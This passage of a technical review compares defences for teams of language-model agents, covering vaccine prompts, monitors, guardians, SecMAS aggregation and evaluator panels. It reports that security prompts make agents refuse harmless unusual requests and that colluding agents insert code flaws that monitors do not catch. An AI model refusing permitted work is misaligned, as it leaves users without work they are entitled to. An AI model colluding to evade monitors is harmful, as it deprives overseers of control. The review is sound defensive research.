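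Whether the instructions are worthwhile depends on how rare and how harmful attacks are. On average, passive instructions stop about 10 more attacks in every 100 and cause about 35 more refusals for every 100 unusual but harmless requests. If agents receive 20 such requests for each attack (an invented ratio), the team refuses about 66 more harmless requests for every additional attack it stops. Those refusals are worth accepting if the attack would destroy the laboratory, but not if it would only misfile a report.

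The averages combine models that responded very differently. Both kinds of instruction made GPT-3.5 Turbo less safe; the share of failed attacks fell from 86% to 72% under one and 67% under the other. The passive vaccine did not help GPT-4o mini, which resisted only half the attacks with or without it. The 36 runs per cell are too few to show that active vaccines protect better than instructions, since a single run changes a cell's result by almost three percentage points.

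All five models date from 2024 or earlier, and newer ones have since replaced them. The attacks were also simple, and none was designed to defeat a vaccine. Peigné and colleagues acknowledge that accepting odd requests is only a proxy for working well together. An agent could accept every request and still coordinate badly, or refuse the odd ones and still do its normal job well.

### Warning honest agents about liars

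Berdoz, Rugli and Wattenhofer (2026), in *Can AI Agents Agree?*, measured the effect of a warning on a team's joint result. Each agent started with a number between 0 and 50, and the team had up to 50 rounds to agree on one of the starting numbers. The agents had no reason to prefer any particular number. They proposed numbers, explained their proposals and voted on whether to stop. The game ended when two thirds voted to stop.

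In some games, the prompt included a warning that the network might contain malicious agents, although it contained none. Teams built on Qwen3-14B, a small open model, reached a valid agreement in 59.1% of these games, compared with 75.4% of games without the warning, where they took about half as long to agree. In most failed games, the agents ran out of time.

The 16-point difference probably overstates the harm from the warning itself, because the comparison prompt assured the agents that everyone was honest. A neutral prompt might have given a result between the two. Language models also should not have to solve this task by discussion. If everyone is honest, a program that makes every agent adopt the lowest starting number always succeeds in one round. Across both prompts, the Qwen3-14B teams succeeded only 67.4% of the time, and teams using a smaller model succeeded 15.8% of the time.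 Designers can avoid much of this loss by leaving agreement to a fixed protocol and using language models only for the work that needs them.

Berdoz and colleagues also added between one and four malicious agents to a team of eight honest ones. The malicious agents rarely caused a false agreement, but they often prevented any agreement. A warning meant to protect against such agents therefore has a similar effect if it makes honest agents hesitate.

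### Measurements on newer models

*ORBIT* (Hagag, Anderson and colleagues, 2026) compared four defences on more recent models, using the same tasks with and without an attack. In the main test, a team built on GPT-5.4 fixed several reported bugs at once in a shared collection of real software. In some runs one agent secretly tried to insert a security flaw, and in others two agents colluded to insert one.

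The first defence was a security prompt, much like the instructions in the laboratory experiment. The second was a monitor, a smaller language model that checks each action before the agent carries it out. The third was a guardian, which also considers earlier actions. The fourth, called dual-LLM, uses one model to read untrusted text and pass a summary to a second model, which does the work and never receives the original text.

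| Defence | Bugs fixed, no attack | Attack succeeds, one compromised agent | Attack succeeds, two colluding agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 55.5% | 72% | 30% |
| Security prompt | 62.5% | 64% | 40% |
| Monitor | 52.0% | 12% | 30% |
| Guardian | 57.5% | 12% | 34% |
| Dual-LLM | 46.5% | 48% | 24% |

Only dual-LLM detectably reduced performance when there was no attack, by about nine percentage points. Its summaries leave out details that the working model needs, even when the text contains nothing malicious.

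The monitor wrongly blocked at least one action in 28% of the harmless tasks, yet the team fixed about as many bugs as before because the agents tried again in a different way. A false alarm does less damage here than in model training, where the server loses an honest participant's message. Raising the monitor's threshold cut false alarms from 27 to three, but increased the compromised agent's success rate from 12% to 30%.

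These results do not rule out side effects from monitoring, because with 50 sets of tasks, the 95% confidence interval for the monitor runs from a loss of nine points to a gain of two. In a separate test where agents allocated work among themselves, the monitor was so slow that the agents got only about 40% of their turns before time ran out. Hagag and colleagues left those runs out of the results. A team with a deadline could lose much more than the table suggests.

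The security prompt caused no visible loss on ordinary programming tasks, but newer models may still have the problem seen in the laboratory experiment. The 2025 paper measured responses to unusual requests, which a suspicious agent is most likely to refuse, and the bug-fixing test contained none. In a smaller test with the older GPT-4o, agents completed 48% of harmless programming tasks without a defence, 38% with the security prompt and 34% with the guardian. Each figure is uncertain by about 13 points, so these differences could be due to chance.

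Neither the monitor nor the guardian reduced successful collusion. Each colluding agent's actions looked harmless on their own, and the flaw appeared only when the team combined them. Using a monitor against collusion therefore adds delays and false alarms without any measurable protection.

Separating instructions from data more strictly can reduce performance more. *AgentSys* (2026) compares defences that protect single agents from instructions planted in the material they work with. CaMeL, the most rigid, blocked every attack, but agents using it completed only 30% of harmless tasks. The paper's own design, which controls what enters an agent's memory, let fewer than 1% of attacks through while agents completed 64% of harmless tasks, so near-complete protection does not require a loss as large as CaMeL's. *HARP* (2026), which tests teams, reports results closer to the usual trade-off.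 Teams using the two defences that stopped the most attacks completed fewer tasks for some types of vulnerability, while a defence that only added a prompt preserved performance but stopped few attacks.

### Choosing the most typical answer

A team can also give the same job to several agents and combine their answers with a robust rule, as a server does with gradients. Wang, Chen and Gong (2026), in *Securing Multi-Agent Systems by Design*, propose such a rule, called SecMAS. A manager agent divides a task into subtasks and gives each one to a group of m agents, of whom at most f are malicious. SecMAS then takes these steps:

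1. An embedding model turns each answer into a list of numbers, so that texts with similar meanings get lists that point in similar directions.
2. The manager calculates the cosine similarity between every pair of answers.
3. Each answer's score is the sum of its similarities to the m − f − 2 other answers most like it.
4. The manager uses the answer with the highest score and discards the rest.

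Suppose ten agents answer and f is 2, so each score adds up six similarities. If honest answers have a similarity of 0.8 to one another, each scores 4.8. Two colluders who send identical false answers have a similarity of 1 to each other, but their other five similarities must be to honest answers. If those are 0.3, each colluder scores 2.5.

SecMAS is essentially Krum for text. If all the embedding vectors have length 1, the squared distance between two of them is 2 minus twice their cosine similarity, so choosing the answer with the highest total similarity also minimises the total squared distance. SecMAS therefore shares Krum's weakness of passing over honest minorities. For example, suppose all ten agents are honest, but three notice an exception that the other seven miss. Similarities are 0.95 among the three, 0.9 among the seven and 0.7 between the groups. When each agent's similarities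 to its six closest peers are added up, the three score 4.7 each and the seven score 5.4, so the manager picks an answer that omits the exception.

The security guarantee assumes that honest answers are very likely to resemble the correct one. If each honest answer has a similarity above 1 − ε to the correct answer, the chosen answer has a similarity above 1 − C²ε, where

C = 1 + 2√((m − f − 2) / (m − 2f − 1))

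For ten agents and f = 2, C² is about 10. If ε is 0.02, the chosen answer's similarity to the correct one is at least about 0.80. If ε is 0.1, this lower bound falls below zero and is no longer useful. In the paper's tests without an attack, the team's final answers had an average similarity of about 0.78 to the correct ones. If the answers to subtasks were no closer than that, the guarantee is too loose to explain why SecMAS worked.

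The experiments are stronger evidence than the theorem. Wang and colleagues tested teams on 500 tasks in education, finance, healthcare, law and news, with two malicious agents in one group of ten. Attackers that repeatedly refined their false answers often defeated the other rules. They almost never defeated SecMAS, even when they knew the rule and could read the honest agents' answers.

### How much performance did SecMAS lose?

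Without an attack, SecMAS scored between 0.88 and 0.90 in the five subject areas and the five other rules scored between 0.88 and 0.91, with no statistically significant differences. One of the other rules simply summarised all the answers, which is the closest thing to an undefended average, so the test found no loss from choosing a single answer.

The test could easily have missed a loss of performance. The score is the similarity between the final answer and the correct one, rescaled to run from 0 to 1, and wrong answers also get high scores. When Wang and colleagues compared the team's correct answers with the false answers the attackers wanted, the score was about 0.65. Most of the useful range therefore lies above 0.65, and a serious mistake could lower the score only slightly.

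The tasks may also have been too easy. When nobody attacked, SecMAS made no errors in any subject, according to a language model that judged the final answers. One language model wrote the tasks and their solutions, and the researchers kept only those whose solutions a second model could verify, which favours problems that language models handle well.

All six rules used groups of ten agents, so comparing them also leaves out the largest overhead, which is that ten agents answering every subtask do roughly ten times the work of one. Unlike honest replicated servers, which all give the same answer, the ten agents may each contribute something different.

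### What a team loses by keeping one answer

Suppose ten honest agents review the same computer program for flaws, and each agent has the same chance of noticing a given flaw, independently of the others. The table compares ways of combining their reviews. The figures come from this invented example, not from an experiment.

| What the team reports | Chance of reporting a flaw that each agent finds half the time | Chance of reporting a flaw that each agent finds one time in ten |
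|---|---|---|
| One agent's review | 50% | 10% |
| Every flaw that anybody found | 99.9% | 65% |
| Flaws that at least three agents found | 95% | 7% |

Choosing one of ten reviews loses most of the benefit of having ten. SecMAS is slightly better than a random choice at catching common flaws, because a typical review tends to contain them, and probably worse at catching rare ones. Reporting every flaw that any reviewer finds works best if all the reviewers are honest, but it lets a single dishonest reviewer add any number of false flaws.

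Requiring three reports stops two liars from adding anything on their own. It loses only five points on common flaws, but it does worse than a single reviewer on rare ones. An observation that only one agent makes looks the same as one that a liar invented. In a task such as code review, another agent could test whether the reported flaw is real. Testing is usually quicker than searching for flaws, and it would let the team keep rare discoveries without trusting the agents that made them. Many recommendations in law or finance cannot be tested this way.

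Variety among agents also affects this trade-off. Wang and colleagues drew their agents from several language models and found that attacks became less successful as the number of models increased. Different models are less likely to make the same mistake, but they also tend to find different information, so a rule that keeps only the most typical answer discards more of what they find.

### Confidence votes and evaluator panels

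A team can judge each answer by its apparent quality instead of comparing it with the others. This could preserve a good minority answer that SecMAS would discard, but it requires a reliable judge.

*Rethinking the Reliability of Multi-agent System* (2025) introduces CP-WBFT, which gives more weight to more confident agents. In the version Wang and colleagues tested, the manager picks the answer with the highest confidence. Either the agent reports its own confidence or a separate trained model estimates it. *Robust Multi-Agent LLMs under Byzantine Faults* (2026) points out that self-reported confidence works only if adversarial agents report theirs honestly. Even without an adversary, an overconfident agent can override a better-informed but cautious one.

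That paper has the receiver estimate the confidence instead, so that a sender cannot set its own weight. It combines this with the filter from W-MSR, the rule that drops neighbours' extreme values in sensor networks, and uses networks that meet the same robustness conditions. Teams that use it therefore also need the extra links those conditions require, even when no agent lies.

In *Byzantine-Robust Decentralized Coordination of LLM Agents* (2025), worker agents answer a question and a panel of other agents scores every answer on several criteria. The system takes the geometric median of each answer's scores, which limits the influence of dishonest evaluators, and uses the answer with the best result. The evaluators exchange messages only once, so a request takes about 221 seconds however many agents are malicious, whereas designs that depend on a leader slow down when they have to replace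 a bad one. According to the paper, the panel can tolerate the full number of dishonest evaluators it is designed for only if the honest workers' answers are good enough.

The geometric median protects against an evaluator that reports false scores. It protects much less against an answer written to mislead every evaluator, because then all the scores are wrong. When attackers had full information about the system, Wang and colleagues' strongest attack succeeded against the panel in 90–94% of tasks, depending on the subject. When they had no access to the honest answers, the rule or the manager's model, it still succeeded about half the time.

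In the tests without an attack, confidence rules and panels scored about the same as SecMAS. Self-reported confidence adds almost no computation. SecMAS adds only an embedding of each answer, which takes far less computation than generating the answer, while a panel adds a language-model call for each evaluator on each answer. When a typical answer is good enough, SecMAS gives more protection than a panel with less computation. A panel makes more sense if the best answer is likely to be unusual and attackers cannot easily mislead the evaluators.

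### Does the structure of the team matter?

Changing how agents communicate can affect security as much as adding a defence. Hagag and colleagues tested the threat from a malicious user, with no hostile agents involved, by giving harmful requests to agents controlling a web browser. Qwen3-235B, an open model, completed 17% of these requests when it worked alone, 36% in a star, where one agent coordinates the rest, and 22% in a mesh, where all agents communicate directly. GPT-5.4 completed at most 4% in any arrangement.

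Some of the same researchers had earlier tested 13 team designs with GPT-4o. The structure that was riskiest for browsing was the safest for writing code:

| Structure | Harmful browsing requests completed | Harmful coding requests completed |
|---|---|---|
| Star | 31% | 17.5% |
| Chain | 16% | 42.5% |
| Mesh | 7% | 20.6% |

One possible explanation is that agents refuse more often when they can see the whole request. A coding agent late in a chain sees only a small technical job. The researchers could not confirm this and had no theory that predicted the results.

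Performance on harmless tasks did not predict security either. The browser designs completed between 81% and 98% of harmless tasks, and between 3% and 38% of harmful requests. With GPT-4o, the mesh was the safest of the three structures for browsing but completed the fewest harmless tasks, 81% compared with 95% to 98% for the other two. With GPT-5.4, a mesh refused or failed every harmful request and completed all 42 harmless tasks. A safer structure therefore only sometimes reduces performance, and designers have to measure both security and performance for their own model and task.

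A team's structure can change its performance by more than most of the defences in this section do. In *TAMAS*, Kavathekar, Jain and colleagues (2025) gave teams 100 harmless tasks and 300 with an attack. Without an attack, GPT-4o completed 79% of the tasks under a central coordinator, 49% when agents took turns in a fixed order and 44% when each agent chose who went next. Mixtral, an older open model, did best with a fixed order, completing 69% compared with 30% under the coordinator. In a different software framework, GPT-4o also did well with a fixed order, completing 85%. Changing a team's structure for security could therefore lower or raise its performance by tens of percentage points even when there is no attack.

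### Choosing a benchmark

Benchmarks for language-model teams increasingly test harmless tasks as well as attacks, but combining the results into one score can obscure how much a defence lowers performance on the harmless tasks. Kavathekar and colleagues score each team by the harmonic mean of its safety and its performance without an attack. GPT-4o under the coordinator scored 37 for safety and 79% for performance, for a combined score of about 50. A defence that lowered performance to 69% without improving safety would reduce the combined score by only about two points. Their study compares teams but tests no defences, so it does not measure how much a defence lowers performance.

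*MAS-Guard* (2026) uses four benchmarks for teams and two for single agents to test whether its safeguards reduce attacks without noticeably harming ordinary work. Based on the laboratory experiment, it would be useful to add harmless but unusual requests, since a defence can leave routine work intact and still make agents refuse anything unfamiliar. The tests could also record the time taken, since some monitors have been slow.

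A designer also needs to know how often attacks will happen, which a benchmark cannot measure. *SoK* (2026), a review of 197 works on the security of teams of language-model agents, cautions that a weakness demonstrated in a test need not be common in deployed systems. If an attack succeeds 72% of the time in a benchmark but almost nobody attempts it against a particular team, a defence that loses even a few points on every harmless task may not be worth using.
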